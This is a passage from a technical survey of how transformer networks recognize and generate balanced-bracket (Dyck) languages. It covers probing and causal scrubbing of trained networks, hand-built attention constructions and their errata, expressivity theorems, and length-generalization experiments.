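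To check their method, Tiwari and colleagues compiled a Dyck-1 program into weights with Tracr, and their probes found the depth there too. This shows that the probes can detect a counter known to exist, but it doesn't show whether a trained network uses the depth they decode. Tiwari and colleagues explicitly make no causal claim.

Singh tried to provide the missing evidence through a causal intervention on networks of the same design. He identified the main direction that a linear probe used to read depth, removed it from the network's final vectors, and passed the resulting vectors to the output layer. On Shuffle-6, the share of strings with every prediction correct fell to almost zero. Removing random directions had no effect.

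The output layer therefore depends on something in that direction. But the experiment can't establish how the network computed it, because Singh changed only the final vectors and didn't rerun the layers before them. Any network that solves the task, by counting or otherwise, must encode in those vectors whether each depth is above zero, since that determines which closing brackets are legal. The random directions are also a weak comparison, because in 64 dimensions a random direction accounts on average for only 1/64 of a vector's squared length.

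### Both tests in a trained recognizer

In 2022, researchers at Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, published a study of a trained network that performs the full recognition task, which includes rejecting invalid strings. The network has three layers with two heads each and classifies strings of up to 40 round brackets. It was right 99.99% of the time on randomly generated strings, 26% of which were balanced.

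The researchers' hypothesis closely resembles the construction, except that the network appears to work from right to left, giving its answer at a marker before the first bracket. At each position, it computes the fraction p of opening brackets from there to the end of the string. This carries the same information as the balance, since averaging +1s and −1s gives 2p − 1. A balanced string must pass two tests: p is exactly 1/2 for the whole string (the totals test) and never above 1/2 for any ending of the string (the order test).

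One head in the first layer computes p. This network has no mask, but the head learned to spread its attention roughly evenly over its own position and the later ones, and to add nearly opposite vectors for opening and closing brackets. The feed-forward steps of the first two layers then turn the fractions into pass-or-fail signals. Two later heads carry the result of the totals test to the marker, and a third does the same for the order test. This third head departs from the construction by concentrating its attention on positions that failed, so a long string doesn't dilute a single error.

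To test the hypothesis, the researchers developed a method called causal scrubbing. A hypothesis specifies which features of the input each part of the network depends on. If a head depends only on whether a string passes the totals test, its output on one string should be interchangeable with its output on any other string that has the same result. Causal scrubbing makes all the permitted replacements at once, using random strings for the parts that are irrelevant under the hypothesis, and measures how much the network's loss (the penalty for wrong or unsure answers) rises. The score is 100% if the loss stays at its original 0.0003, and 0% if it rises to 4.30, the loss when the network's answers are shuffled among the strings.

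| Hypothesis | Loss | Performance recovered | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two heads report the totals test and one reports the order test | 0.52 | 88% | 88% |
| The totals heads also check that the first bracket is an opening one | 0.30 | 93% | 91% |
| As above, and the totals heads get their information from p | 0.53 | 88% | 87% |
| As above, but tracing only the order head, position by position | 0.97 | 77% | 85% |
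| The same, with p adjusted for the first head's uneven attention | 0.68 | 84% | 88% |
| Both heads' inputs traced, with the adjusted p | 1.22 | 72% | 82% |

The broad division into two tests is well supported, and the evidence comes from interventions, which makes it stronger than a correlation or a probe. It is also the only evidence here that training can produce the second half of the construction, in which errors from many positions reach the final answer. The account fits less well as it becomes more detailed, recovering 93% when it covers only the three heads' outputs but 72% when it also covers where the information in those outputs comes from.

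Even the high scores are hard to interpret. The simplest version scored 88% although it was wrong about the totals heads, which also reject strings that have equal totals but start with a closing bracket, such as `)(()`. The researchers knew this from earlier work, and they note that they couldn't have learned it from the score alone. They also replaced the first-layer head's contribution to the totals test with its output on a random string. The network still recovered 84%, compared with 88% when the replacement string had to agree with the original on the test. By this measure, only four percentage points support the claim that this head supplies the totals.

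The 72% for the full account looks worse when the scrubbed network is compared with a rule that ignores the string and always assigns a 26% chance of balance. That rule has a loss of 0.57, less than half the scrubbed network's 1.22. The scrubbed network is still more accurate, at 82% against 74% for always answering "unbalanced". Its loss is so high because it assigns very high probability to its answers, even when the replacements make them wrong.

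Some of the lost performance comes from the procedure's strictness. When the researchers traced the order head position by position, they drew its input at each position from a different string. One slightly suspicious input among up to 40 can make the network reject a balanced string. Splitting those inputs further raised the score from 77% to 84%, but the researchers concluded that the gain was spurious, because mixing several strings at one position had obscured signals that their hypothesis did not explain.

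They also found signs that another head detects some order failures and passes them to one of the totals heads, a route that the hypothesis leaves out. Their account of how the feed-forward steps compute the order test remained vague, and the experiments covered only random strings, not the adversarial ones on which the network struggled. One of the researchers later wrote that they didn't really know what the percentages meant, and proposed judging an explanation by whether it helps someone do something, such as construct strings that fool the network.

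## Cancelling matched pairs layer by layer

Separate counters for each bracket type can't catch the error in `([)]`. Another method is to remove every opening bracket and closing bracket of the same type that stand next to each other, in that order, and repeat on what is left. A string belongs to Dyck-k exactly when repeated passes remove everything. In `[()]`, the first pass removes `()` and the second removes `[]`. In `([)]`, no matching brackets are adjacent, so nothing can be removed.

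Yao and colleagues turned this procedure into a hard-attention recognizer for Dyck-(k, D). Each of the first D layers makes one pass, and a final layer checks whether any brackets are left.

### The vector and the update rules

The string sits between a start token and an end token, and its length n includes both. The vector at each position i has five parts:

- the type, a binary code for the kind of bracket
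- the openness bit oᵢ, which is 1 for opening brackets and the start token, and 0 for closing brackets and the end token
- the position, i/n
- the match bit mᵢ, which becomes 1 when the bracket cancels
- the error bit eᵢ, which becomes 1 when the bracket meets one of the wrong type.

Only the match and error bits change from layer to layer. Each layer has three heads, one of which copies the position's own vector. The left head attends only to earlier positions and gives position j the score j/n − mⱼ, where mⱼ is the match bit. Unmatched tokens score above 0 and matched ones score 0 or less, so the head retrieves the nearest unmatched token to the left. The right head attends only to later positions and uses the score 1 − j/n − mⱼ to retrieve the nearest unmatched token to the right.

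An opening bracket then uses the token from the right head, and a closing bracket uses the token from the left head. Let xᵢ be 1 if the fetched token has the opposite openness, and sᵢ be 1 if it has the same type. The feed-forward network computes

mᵢ′ = mᵢ ∨ (xᵢ ∧ sᵢ)

eᵢ′ = eᵢ ∨ (¬mᵢ ∧ xᵢ ∧ ¬sᵢ)

where ∨ means "or", ∧ means "and" and ¬ means "not". If both brackets open or both close, nothing changes.

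In the final layer, the last position attends to the whole string with the score eⱼ + 1 − mⱼ and fetches the pair (eⱼ, mⱼ). If every token has matched without error, all the scores are 0 and it fetches (0, 1). Any leftover or mismatched bracket scores at least 1 and receives the attention, so the network accepts only if it fetches (0, 1).

### A valid string and a mismatched one

For D = 2, the string `[()]` goes through the first two layers as follows:

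| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token | start | `[` | `(` | `)` | `]` | end |
| Match bit at the outset | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Token fetched in layer 1 | `[` | `(` | `)` | `(` | `)` | `]` |
| Match bit after layer 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Token fetched in layer 2 | `[` | `]` | `]` | `[` | `[` | `]` |
| Match bit after layer 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

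The inner pair cancels in layer 1. In layer 2, the right head at `[` gives the two matched brackets scores of −1/2 and −2/3, and `]` a score of 1/6. It therefore skips the inner pair, and the outer pair cancels. The network sets no error bit and accepts.

This version corrects two mistakes in the published construction. One is that the printed error rule lacks the condition ¬mᵢ. In layer 2, attention from the inner `(` retrieves `]`, a closing bracket of another type. Without the condition, the rule would wrongly flag the inner pair as an error, and the network would reject a valid string.

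The other slip is in the start and end tokens. Their match bits begin at 0 in the paper, so they act as an extra outermost pair. If a string reaches depth D, its brackets use all D passes, the start and end tokens are still unmatched at the final check, and the network rejects the string. The paper's appendix on this construction doesn't address the problem, but setting both match bits to 1 initially fixes it. The tokens are still useful because they give every bracket something to fetch on both sides. In `)(`, for example, the closing bracket fetches the start token, which has the wrong type, and sets its error bit.

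In the mismatched string `([)]`, the square opening bracket and the round closing bracket fetch each other in layer 1. Because their types differ, both set their error bits. The first bracket in the string fetches another opening bracket and the last fetches another closing bracket, so neither sets a bit. Since no match bit has changed, layer 2 repeats the same lookups. At the final check, the two brackets with errors score 2, the last position fetches (1, 0), and the network rejects the string.

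Other invalid strings fail without any error bit. In `(()`, the first bracket has no partner, so its match bit is still 0 at the end. The string `((()))` fails the same way when D = 2, because its outermost pair would need a third pass.

### Why depth costs layers

A pair can cancel only after everything inside it has cancelled, and each layer reads the match bits that record this from the previous layer. Length alone doesn't increase the number of layers needed, since all positions update at once. A thousand copies of `()` in a row cancel in one layer, while the six symbols of `((()))` take three. No part of the vector stores the depth, so the depth limit comes only from the number of layers.

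Dyck-(8, 10) therefore takes 11 layers, but eight numbers per token are enough: three bits for the type, one to mark the start and end tokens, and the other four parts. The other construction in the same paper generates Dyck-(k, D) with two layers by computing depth directly, so the larger number of layers comes from this method rather than from the language.

### Whether precision must grow with length

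The position i/n has n possible values, so storing a distinct value for each position requires at least log₂ n bits, about 10 for a thousand tokens and 20 for a million. With fewer bits, two unmatched brackets could have the same position value, and the head couldn't select the nearer one.

Yao and colleagues also made the much stronger claim that no hard-attention network can recognize even Dyck-(k, 2) if its precision grows more slowly than log n. They fix the symbols at a small set of positions, chosen so that every head attends only to fixed symbols. The output at each remaining position then depends only on the symbol there. With p bits per number, L layers and H heads, the number of fixed symbols grows roughly as 2 to the power of a constant times L²Hp. If p grows more slowly than log n, the fixed symbols make up less than 1% of the string for long enough strings. The network's answer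 would then depend only on that 1%, and it would miss errors everywhere else.

This proof is wrong. Yang, Chiang and Angluin (2023), in *Masked Hard-Attention Transformers Recognize Exactly the Star-Free Languages*, give a program for Dyck-(1, 2) that needs only a constant number of bits. They also report that Binghui Peng, a co-author of the original paper, told them the lemma behind the proof is false. The problem shows up in a predecessor head, which scores all earlier positions equally and breaks ties toward the nearest one, so it always fetches the previous symbol. Making its output independent of that symbol at every position would require fixing at least about half of the string.

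The program cancels pairs much as Yao and colleagues' network does, but without position numbers. All unmatched tokens tie for the highest score. The left head breaks ties to the right and the right head breaks them to the left, so each fetches the nearest unmatched token. Precision can stay constant because each new vector depends only on the old vector and one fetched vector per head. A finite alphabet therefore produces only finitely many vectors, however long the string is.

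Masks and tie-breaking thus supply the order information that i/n supplied in the original. If a network has neither, and has only a fixed number of different position encodings, two positions in a long enough string must share an encoding. The network then cannot detect whether the symbols at those positions have been swapped. Yang, Chiang and Angluin use this pigeonhole argument for unmasked attention. For example, if positions 1 and 3 share an encoding, the network gives the same answer for `(())` and `)(()`.

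### Star-free languages

The program for Dyck-(1, 2) illustrates a general theorem about star-free languages. A language is star-free if one can build it from single symbols using union, concatenation and complement (taking all the strings that are not in a language), without the "star" operation, which repeats a pattern any number of times. Dyck-(1, 1) consists of repetitions of `()`, but it is star-free because its nonempty strings are exactly those that don't start with `)`, don't end with `(`, and contain neither `((` nor `))`. The strings of even length over a single letter form a regular language that is not star-free, because recognizing them requires counting modulo 2.

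Yang, Chiang and Angluin prove that masked hard-attention transformers without positional encodings recognize exactly the star-free languages. The masks must be strict, meaning a position can't attend to itself. The proof uses linear temporal logic, a logic for statements about the order of events that was already known to define the same class. In this logic, "A since B" is true at a position if B held at some earlier position and A has held at every position in between. One attention head can check this by attending to the nearest earlier position where B holds or A fails, and reading whether B holds there.

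Every Dyck-(k, D) language is star-free. Unbounded Dyck-k is not even regular, so any one of these transformers fails beyond some depth. Michael Hahn had already proved in 2020 that hard-attention transformers can't recognize Dyck-1. The averaging network of the previous section handles Dyck-1 at any depth, but the margin between its answers shrinks as the input gets longer, whereas the cancelling network's bits stay at exactly 0 or 1.

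Seemingly minor details of attention affect what the network can recognize. Language models normally let a position attend to itself. With hard attention and no positional encodings, the network then can't detect whether a symbol has been repeated, so it can't distinguish `()` from `(()` and fails even on Dyck-(1, 1). *Unique Hard Attention* (2025) shows that future-masked transformers become strictly weaker if ties always go to the leftmost position. Cancelling depends on fetching the nearest of several tokens with equal attention scores, but this tie-breaking rule makes a head fetch the farthest.

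For any number of layers, Yang, Chiang and Angluin give a language that future-masked hard-attention transformers need one more layer to recognize. Strings in these languages must contain a run of a given number of a's once all c's are deleted, so the result doesn't determine how many layers a bracket language needs.

### What softmax loses

Yao and colleagues note that multiplying the scores by a factor on the order of n log(nD) lets softmax imitate their network. For a thousand tokens and D = 2, that factor is about 7,600, ignoring constants. It grows with n for the same reason as in tie-breaking.

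With fixed precision and no positional encodings, softmax attention can't cancel matched pairs layer by layer. *Characterizing the Expressivity of Fixed-Precision Transformer Language Models* (2025) shows that, under these conditions, soft attention is exactly as expressive as average hard attention and strictly weaker than unique hard attention that breaks ties to the right. Such a network can detect that something occurred earlier, but it has no general way to find the most recent occurrence.

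To recognize Dyck-(1, 2), a transformer needs to identify the last double bracket before each run of `()` pairs. The run lies inside an outer pair if that double bracket was `((`, and outside if it was `))`. In a long string, both may have occurred many times. Li and Cotterell (2026), in *Characterizing the Expressivity of Local Attention in Transformers*, prove that fixed-precision soft attention without positional encodings can't recognize this language even if some heads attend only to the previous position, though such heads do make Dyck-(1, 1) recognizable.

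Li and Cotterell's experiments agree with the theory. They trained networks on strings of up to 40 symbols and tested them on strings of 41 to 500, with five random seeds and three learning rates. Without positional encodings, the best networks with both kinds of head were perfect on Dyck-(1, 1) up to length 500. No network was perfect on Dyck-(1, 2) at every longer length.

### What the 2026 verification covers

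In *An Algebra of Transformers*, Wang, Wang and Kang (2026) formally verified the depth-two network for a single bracket type. They used a version from the *Cookbook*, in which Yang and colleagues replace the match bit with an "active bit" that starts at 1 and drops to 0 when a bracket cancels. Brackets of a single type can't mismatch, so the network needs no error bit.

Wang and colleagues describe the network in a process algebra, a formalism for reasoning about sequences of actions. They prove that the network takes in a string, outputs the final active bits and returns to waiting for input. In the proof, they replace every internal step, such as an attention lookup or an addition, with a "silent" action and then remove the silent actions. This shows that the steps fit together in the right order, but not that the arithmetic inside them is correct. They state without proof that the string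 is valid exactly when all the active bits are 0, and they leave that final test to something outside the network.

The 2025 *Cookbook* has a sign error in its score for finding the nearest active bracket. The printed score is i/n − (aᵢ − 1), where aᵢ is the active bit. This adds 1 to the score of every bracket that has already cancelled, when it should subtract 1. In `(())`, the last bracket would fetch the cancelled `)` beside it, and the outer pair would never cancel. *An Algebra of Transformers* repeats the formula. It also defines the fetched brackets correctly in words and symbols, and the proof goes through because no step compares the formula with that definition.

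### Whether trained models cancel pairs

None of the studies of trained models covered here reports layer-by-layer cancelling, but this is weak evidence that it never happens, because hardly anyone has looked for it. *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (2023), for example, takes its hypothesis about trained bracket models from Yao and colleagues' two-layer construction. *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (2024) describes a circuit for nested brackets in a language model trained on natural text, which its authors believe is the first of its kind. The paper doesn't compare the circuit with any hand-written algorithm.

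Some trained networks can't use this method because of their architecture. Yao and colleagues trained two-layer networks on languages with depths of up to 15, and these predicted closing brackets with over 99.9% accuracy at the training lengths. Cancelling would need about 15 layers at depth 15. Their ten-layer networks had enough layers for Dyck-(8, 10), but they used future masking, so an opening bracket couldn't receive information from the closing bracket that follows it and could never set its match bit. According to the star-free theorem, future-masked networks can still recognize every Dyck-(k, D), but they need a different program.

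The Redwood Research network had no mask, so information could pass between brackets in both directions. But its three layers would allow only two cancelling passes and a final check, which is too few for most balanced strings of 40 brackets. The network learned to count instead.

A fairer test would use a network without future masking, with at least D + 1 layers, on a language with several bracket types, so that counting alone isn't enough. If the network cancels pairs, a probe on each layer should be able to decode which pairs have already matched, and each layer should add one more level of nesting. Erasing that information for an inner pair should stop the pair around it from matching in the next layer.

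## Finding the last open bracket by its depth

The cancelling network needs another layer for every level of nesting, but the two-layer generator by Yao and colleagues does not. Its first layer computes the depth at each position, and the second uses that depth to find the last open bracket.

The method relies on the fact that the stack top is the nearest opening bracket, at or before the current position, whose depth equals the current depth d. If an opening bracket at depth d has since closed, closing it took the depth down to d − 1, and the depth could only return to d through a later opening bracket. The nearest opening bracket at depth d must therefore still be open. For example, after the prefix `[()`, the depth is 1 and the only opening bracket at that depth is `[`, so if the next token is a closing bracket, it must be `]`.

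### From an average to an angle

Each position starts with a code for the bracket type, the openness bit oᵢ, the position i/n and two blanks for the depth. Here n is the maximum length. The first layer averages +1 for opening brackets and −1 for closing ones over the prefix, as the bracket counter does, and obtains dᵢ/i, where dᵢ is the depth. The start token has openness 1 but must add 0 to this sum. (The published formula would give it +1, although the paper's output rule assumes a depth of 0 after the start token.)

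The average doesn't work for matching depths directly, because depth 1 is stored as 0.5 at position 2 and 0.25 at position 4. Even the depth itself, stored as a single number, would be a poor key, because attention scores are products, and dᵢdⱼ is largest for the deepest bracket rather than the one whose depth equals dᵢ.

Storing the depth as a direction solves both problems. A second head uses the start token to compute 1/i. From dᵢ/i and 1/i, the feed-forward network forms the pair

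((D + 2 − dᵢ)/i, dᵢ/i)

Layer normalization removes the common factor 1/i, and ReLU then discards the negative copies that keep the mean at zero. Apart from a constant factor, the result is the unit vector uᵢ = (cos θ, sin θ), with

θ(d) = arctan(d / (D + 2 − d))

For D = 2:

| Depth | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pair before division by i | (4, 0) | (3, 1) | (2, 2) | (1, 3) |
| Angle θ | 0° | 18.4° | 45° | 71.6° |
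| Unit vector | (1, 0) | (0.95, 0.32) | (0.71, 0.71) | (0.32, 0.95) |

Depth 3 never occurs in a valid string, but the encoding can represent it. The pair for depth 1 is (1.5, 0.5) at position 2 and (0.75, 0.25) at position 4. Both point in the same direction, so both become (0.95, 0.32) when scaled to length 1.

The simpler pair (1/i, dᵢ/i) would also give each depth its own angle, arctan d, but the angles would get closer together as depth increases. For D = 10, depths 9 and 10 would be only 0.6° apart, while the published encoding keeps all neighbouring depths at least 5° apart.

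### Scoring the brackets

In the second layer, position i gives every visible position j the score

sᵢⱼ = 20D² (uᵢ · uⱼ) + j/n + 2oⱼ

The dot product of two unit vectors is the cosine of the angle between them, so it reaches its maximum of 1 when the depths are equal. With D = 2 and n = 8, the last position of the prefix `[()` computes these scores:

| Position j | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
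| Token | start | `[` | `(` | `)` |
| Depth | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 80 (uᵢ · uⱼ) | 75.9 | 80 | 71.6 | 80 |
| j/n | 0.125 | 0.25 | 0.375 | 0.5 |
| 2oⱼ | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Score | 78.0 | **82.25** | 73.9 | 80.5 |

The square bracket scores highest, by a margin of 1.75. Without the bonus for opening brackets, the closing bracket at position 4 would score higher, because it has the same depth and is more recent. The network would then retrieve a round bracket and predict `)`. The bonus is 2 because j/n can differ by almost 1 between two positions, and an opening bracket near the start of a long string must still score highest by a clear margin.

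The factor 20D² makes a difference in depth outweigh the other two terms. With a factor of 1 instead of 80, `[` would score 3.25 and `(` would score 3.27, so the network would fetch `(`, which has already been closed. Yao and colleagues show that the dot product for two different depths is always less than 1 − 1/(10D²). A wrong depth therefore lowers the score by more than 2 points, which is enough to cancel the opening bonus.

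The position term j/n breaks ties between opening brackets at the same depth. After `()[`, both `(` and `[` are at depth 1. Without j/n, both would score 82, and average hard attention would return a blend of round and square. The position term raises `(` to 82.25 and `[` to 82.5, so attention selects `[`.

### From the fetched bracket to the next symbol

The second feed-forward network receives the current depth and the type of the stack top. It allows opening brackets if the depth is below D. To select the closing bracket, it compares binary codes. Suppose round brackets have the code 01, square brackets 10 and the start token 00. The network writes the fetched code followed by its complement, so fetching `[` gives 1001. The output weights for each closing bracket contain the pattern built in the same way from its own type's code, and those for the end marker contain 0011. The dot product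 counts the ones that two patterns share. When `[` is fetched, it is 2 for `]`, 1 for the end marker and 0 for `)`.

Legal opening brackets also score 2, and illegal ones score 0. After `[()`, softmax turns these scores into probabilities of 28% each for `(`, `[` and `]`, 11% for the end marker and 4% for `)`. Across all the states of Dyck-(2, 2), legal symbols always get more than 26% and illegal ones less than 21%, so a threshold of ε = 0.25 separates them. With many bracket types, each legal opening bracket gets a smaller share of the probability, so the builder has to multiply the scores by a constant to keep legal and illegal symbols apart.

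The codes in this example are one bit longer than the paper's, which use log₂ k bits, rounded up. When k is a power of two, the paper's code length leaves no free code for an empty stack, so one type of closing bracket would look legal at depth 0. The paper's output weights also have no row for the end marker. The full construction also has a rule that forbids opening brackets once there are just enough positions left to close the ones already open.

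### What softmax and rounding demand

The second layer's lookup is a hard-attention head that softmax only approximates, although the paper presents the network as a soft-attention one. The approximation is fairly good after `[()`, where `[` gets 84% of the weight. After `()[`, the correct bracket gets only 56%, because the two candidates differ only in the position term.

The highest score can lead the next by as little as 2/n, since two opening brackets at the same depth are at least two positions apart. By Yang and colleagues' formula for rounding fetched bits correctly, a network for D = 10 and n = 700 would have to multiply its scores by about 3,000. The top scores would then be near six million, and the highest could lead the next by less than nine. A 32-bit number can still represent that difference, but it would be surprising if training produced such weights.

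The small constant that software adds during layer normalization causes a worse problem. It shrinks the depth vector more at later positions, where the numbers before normalization are smaller. Suppose D = 2, n = 1,000, the constant is the usual 10⁻⁵, and the normalized vector contains only the four depth components. An opening bracket at depth 1 and position 100 then scores about 0.8 points lower on the depth term than one at position 2, and only about 0.1 higher on the position term. Unless the builder shrinks the constant, the network would fetch the earlier bracket even if it closed long ago.

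### Recognition and unlimited depth

Yao and colleagues turn the generator into a recognizer by adding a third layer. The first layer now shifts every legal depth up by one and clips the rest, so depths below zero get an angle of 0° and depths above D get 90°. Either angle sets an error bit.

In the second layer, each closing bracket attends to the most recent opening bracket whose depth equals the depth just before the closing bracket. In `([)]`, the depth just before `)` is 2, so `)` attends to `[`, and their types don't match. The third layer collects the errors from all positions, as the last layer of the cancelling network does.

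The generator also extends to unbounded Dyck-k if n replaces D in the formula for the angle. Neighbouring depths can then be only about 1/n apart in angle, so the position term has to shrink to j/n³ to avoid outweighing the difference between them. For strings of 700 symbols, one step in position would change the score by 3 × 10⁻⁹. Hahn's theorem doesn't rule out this construction, because it uses layer normalization without the small constant. Yao and colleagues doubt that training would find it.

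### Memory compared with a recurrent network

Yao and colleagues count memory as the number of values stored per token in each layer. Their generator needs memory proportional to log k, because only the type code gets longer with more bracket types. John Hewitt and colleagues proved in 2020 that a recurrent network, which reads one symbol at a time and carries forward a fixed-size summary, needs memory proportional to D log k because it has to hold the whole stack. For Dyck-(8, 10), a full stack takes 10 × 3 = 30 bits, while the transformer's type code takes three or four.

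The transformer saves this space by keeping the input and looking up a bracket when it needs one, instead of storing the stack. It still keeps a vector for every token, so the comparison is of network width, not total storage. The transformer also needs precision that grows with log n, while Hewitt's recurrent network needs only a constant number of bits. The transformer's running time grows with the square of the input length, while the recurrent network's grows linearly.

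### Why one layer is not enough

The lookup in the second layer needs depths that the first layer has already computed. For recognition, Bhattamishra, Hahn and colleagues (2024), in *Separations in the Representational Capabilities of Transformers and Recurrent Architectures*, proved that a single layer can't avoid this problem unless it is very large. To decide whether strings of length N belong to Dyck-(2, 2), a one-layer transformer must satisfy

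width × heads ≥ (N − 1) / (3(p + log₂ N))

where p is the number of bits per value. At fixed precision, the required size therefore grows almost in proportion to the length.

In the proof, two people share the string: Alice knows the symbols at odd positions and Bob knows those at even positions. In a one-layer transformer, each head's output is a weighted average of vectors that each depend on one symbol and its position. Alice and Bob can each add up their own share of the average, so they only need to exchange the totals. This takes at most 3(p + log₂ N) bits for each unit of width in each head. A small network would therefore let them decide whether the string is valid by exchanging few bits.

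For strings of length N, any correct exchange between Alice and Bob takes at least N − 1 bits. In a valid string of Dyck-(2, 2), the symbols at odd positions, which Alice holds, determine the symbols at even positions, which Bob holds. If Alice has `[` and `)`, the string can only be `[()]`, so Bob must have `(` and `]`. Combining Alice's half of one valid string with Bob's half of a different one therefore always gives an invalid string, as when Alice's half of `[()]` and Bob's half of `([])` make `[[))`. There are 2^(N−1) valid strings of length N, and a correct exchange has to distinguish all of them.

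The same argument doesn't apply to recurrent networks, which correspond to a different division of the string. If Alice has the first half and Bob the second, she only has to tell him which brackets are still open, and there are at most two.

Bhattamishra and colleagues also trained recognizers on this language, using up to 16 million examples at each length. One-layer networks of width 256 were almost perfect up to length 100 but performed worse on longer strings. Two-layer networks of width 64 were almost perfect up to length 400. The results fit the theorem's prediction about layers, but the theorem can't explain why the one-layer networks failed at such short lengths. With one head and 32-bit numbers, it rules out a width of 256 only for strings longer than about 36,000 symbols. At length 200, either a one-layer solution exists and training didn't find it, or the true limit is much stricter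 than the proven one.

The bound also assumes that each position's vector contains no information about the rest of the string. *MapFormer* (2025) describes an architecture whose positional encoding accumulates information from the symbols read so far. A single layer with this encoding learned to generate Dyck-2. After training on sequences of length 32 and depth 4, it also generalized to longer and deeper ones, while the baseline transformers needed a second layer even to learn the training distribution. This accumulation replaces part of the first layer's computation in the two-layer construction.

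### The training tests of 2021

Yao and colleagues trained networks on Dyck-(8, 10) to find out whether gradient descent could reach what they had built by hand. The training data consisted of two million tokens in strings of up to 700 symbols, and the test strings had 701 to 1,400. Each network had one attention head with future masking, 30 values per token, and between one and ten layers. The main comparison was between three positional encodings:

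- fixed sines and cosines, added to the token embedding
- a learned vector for each position, also added to the embedding
- the single number i/6000, stored in a component of its own.

At the training lengths, all three were almost perfect with two or more layers. On the longer strings, only the networks with the single number, i/6000, stayed almost perfect, even with ten layers. Beyond position 700, the other two encodings used vectors that were absent from training, as in the counting experiments. The values of i/6000 above 0.117 were also new, but they keep increasing linearly with position, so a comparison such as "larger means more recent" can still work.

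The construction led to a useful design choice by suggesting this encoding. The experiment doesn't show which part of the choice mattered, because the third encoding differs from the others in two ways. It is a single increasing number, and it has its own component. The experiment also didn't test networks with no positional encoding.

Hayakawa and Sato filled that gap in *Theoretical Analysis of Hierarchical Language Recognition and Generation by Transformers* (2024), training networks on Dyck-8 strings of up to 700 symbols and testing them on strings of up to 840. Networks with a positional encoding were more accurate at the training lengths, but their accuracy dropped sharply on longer strings, while networks without one lost only a little accuracy. So networks can generalize well without i/n, although these test strings were at most 20% longer than the training strings, compared with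 100% in the earlier experiment.

Hayakawa and Sato also construct a three-layer transformer that generates unbounded Dyck-k without positional encoding. The first layer uses the start token to compute a substitute for position, the second computes the depth, and the third does the lookup. Like Yao and colleagues, they normalize inside the feed-forward network instead of before or after each step. Language models of 124 million parameters did about as well with this placement as with the usual ones. However, the proofs assume unlimited numerical precision, and some steps involve very large values.

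The advantage of i/n didn't carry over to ordinary text. When Yao and colleagues trained language models on Wikipedia articles, encoding position as i/n gave a validation loss of 1.55, compared with 1.31 for learned encodings. *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* likewise found in 2026 that different tasks need different encodings to generalize to longer inputs, and that current theories don't account for this.

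Yao and colleagues tested the memory claim by comparing two-layer transformers with an LSTM, a widely used recurrent network. On the longer Dyck-(8, 10) strings, the transformer passed 95% accuracy with 30 values per token and the LSTM with 50. They then tried languages with up to 128 bracket types and depths of up to 15. The transformers scored above 94% on longer strings in every case. The LSTMs fell below 80% on the three hardest languages, where a full stack takes between 70 and 105 bits. This gap is in the direction the theory predicts, but a state of 50 ordinary floating-point numbers can hold far more than 105 bits, so lack of capacity alone can't explain the LSTMs' failures.

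### What the accuracy leaves open

The accuracy measure covers only part of the task. It is the share of positions, among those where the next symbol is a closing bracket, at which the network gives the correct type more than 80% of the probability it assigns to closing brackets. A network could score 100% without learning the depth limit or when the string may end. It would need to identify the stack top, but the score doesn't depend on how it does this.

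The construction uses two layers, but trained networks with five or ten layers did just as well. Their accuracy reveals little about their method, since they could have computed depth in the first layer and copied it through the rest, or spread a different calculation over all of them.

Testing on deeper strings also doesn't show whether a trained network uses this construction. According to *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, two-layer networks trained on strings of depth up to 10 chose the right closing bracket about 75% of the time in a test set that included much deeper strings. The construction would also succeed only partly. With D = 10, its angles still separate depths 11 and 12, and it starts to confuse depths only at 13, where D + 2 − d becomes negative and ReLU sets it to zero. Even on the deepest strings, it would match the shallower brackets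 correctly. To distinguish the construction from other methods, researchers have to check where the second layer attends and whether depth determines this.

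## How many different weight settings solve the same bracket task

A transformer can find the next closing bracket by attending to the top of the stack, but Wen and colleagues proved in 2023 that many other solutions exist, including some whose attention patterns do not reflect the nesting at all. A two-layer network can attend evenly to the whole prefix and still predict the right bracket if the contributions of matched brackets cancel.

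### A minimal first layer

The proof concerns two-layer networks with future masking that generate Dyck-(k, D). It assumes what Wen and colleagues call a minimal first layer, whose output at each position depends only on the bracket there and its depth. The depth encoding by Yao and colleagues meets this condition, but their second layer also uses the position number i/n, which isn't determined by bracket and depth alone.

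The assumption can only reduce the number of solutions, because a network that may use positions can ignore them. It rules out exact stack-top attention. The stack top is `[` in `()[()` and `(` in `[](()`. Both strings contain one `(` and one `[` at depth 1 and end in the same bracket at the same depth. Without position information, the second layer must give the two depth-1 opening brackets the same relative weights in both strings, so it can't favour the right one in both. The layer needs some other way to disregard brackets that have already closed.

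### Why a matched pair must leave nothing behind

Suppose the last symbol is a closing bracket and at least one bracket is still open. (After an opening bracket, the stack top is that bracket itself.) In this architecture, layer normalization acts directly on the attention output and removes any common factor, including the softmax denominator. What matters is therefore the direction of the sum

U = Σⱼ exp(sⱼ) vⱼ

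where sⱼ is the score of position j and vⱼ its value vector, with the mean already subtracted. The argument resembles the pumping lemma for regular languages, which concerns parts of a string that one can repeat any number of times:

1. Take a valid prefix whose sum is U₀ and insert β copies of a matched pair somewhere before the last symbol. The first layer passes on only bracket and depth, so the other terms stay the same. The sum becomes U₀ + βS, where S is the contribution of one pair.
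2. Suppose S is not zero. As β grows, βS outweighs U₀, and the normalized sum approaches S/‖S‖ whatever U₀ was.
3. Now take two prefixes that end in the same bracket at the same depth but have different stack tops. The stack top affects the prediction only through U₀, so with enough inserted pairs the two predictions become almost identical.
4. The inserted pairs don't change which closing bracket is correct, and the two prefixes need different ones. A network that is right at every length must therefore have S = 0.

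For a pair whose brackets have scores s₁ and s₂ and values v₁ and v₂, S = 0 means that exp(s₁)v₁ = −exp(s₂)v₂. The two values point in opposite directions, and

s₁ − s₂ = ln(‖v₂‖ / ‖v₁‖)

The right-hand side doesn't involve the last symbol, so the difference between the two scores must be the same whichever closing bracket comes last. Let a and b be the first layer's outputs for the two brackets of a pair, and c and c′ its outputs for any two closing brackets that could come last. Then

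(a − b)ᵀ KᵀQ (c − c′) = 0

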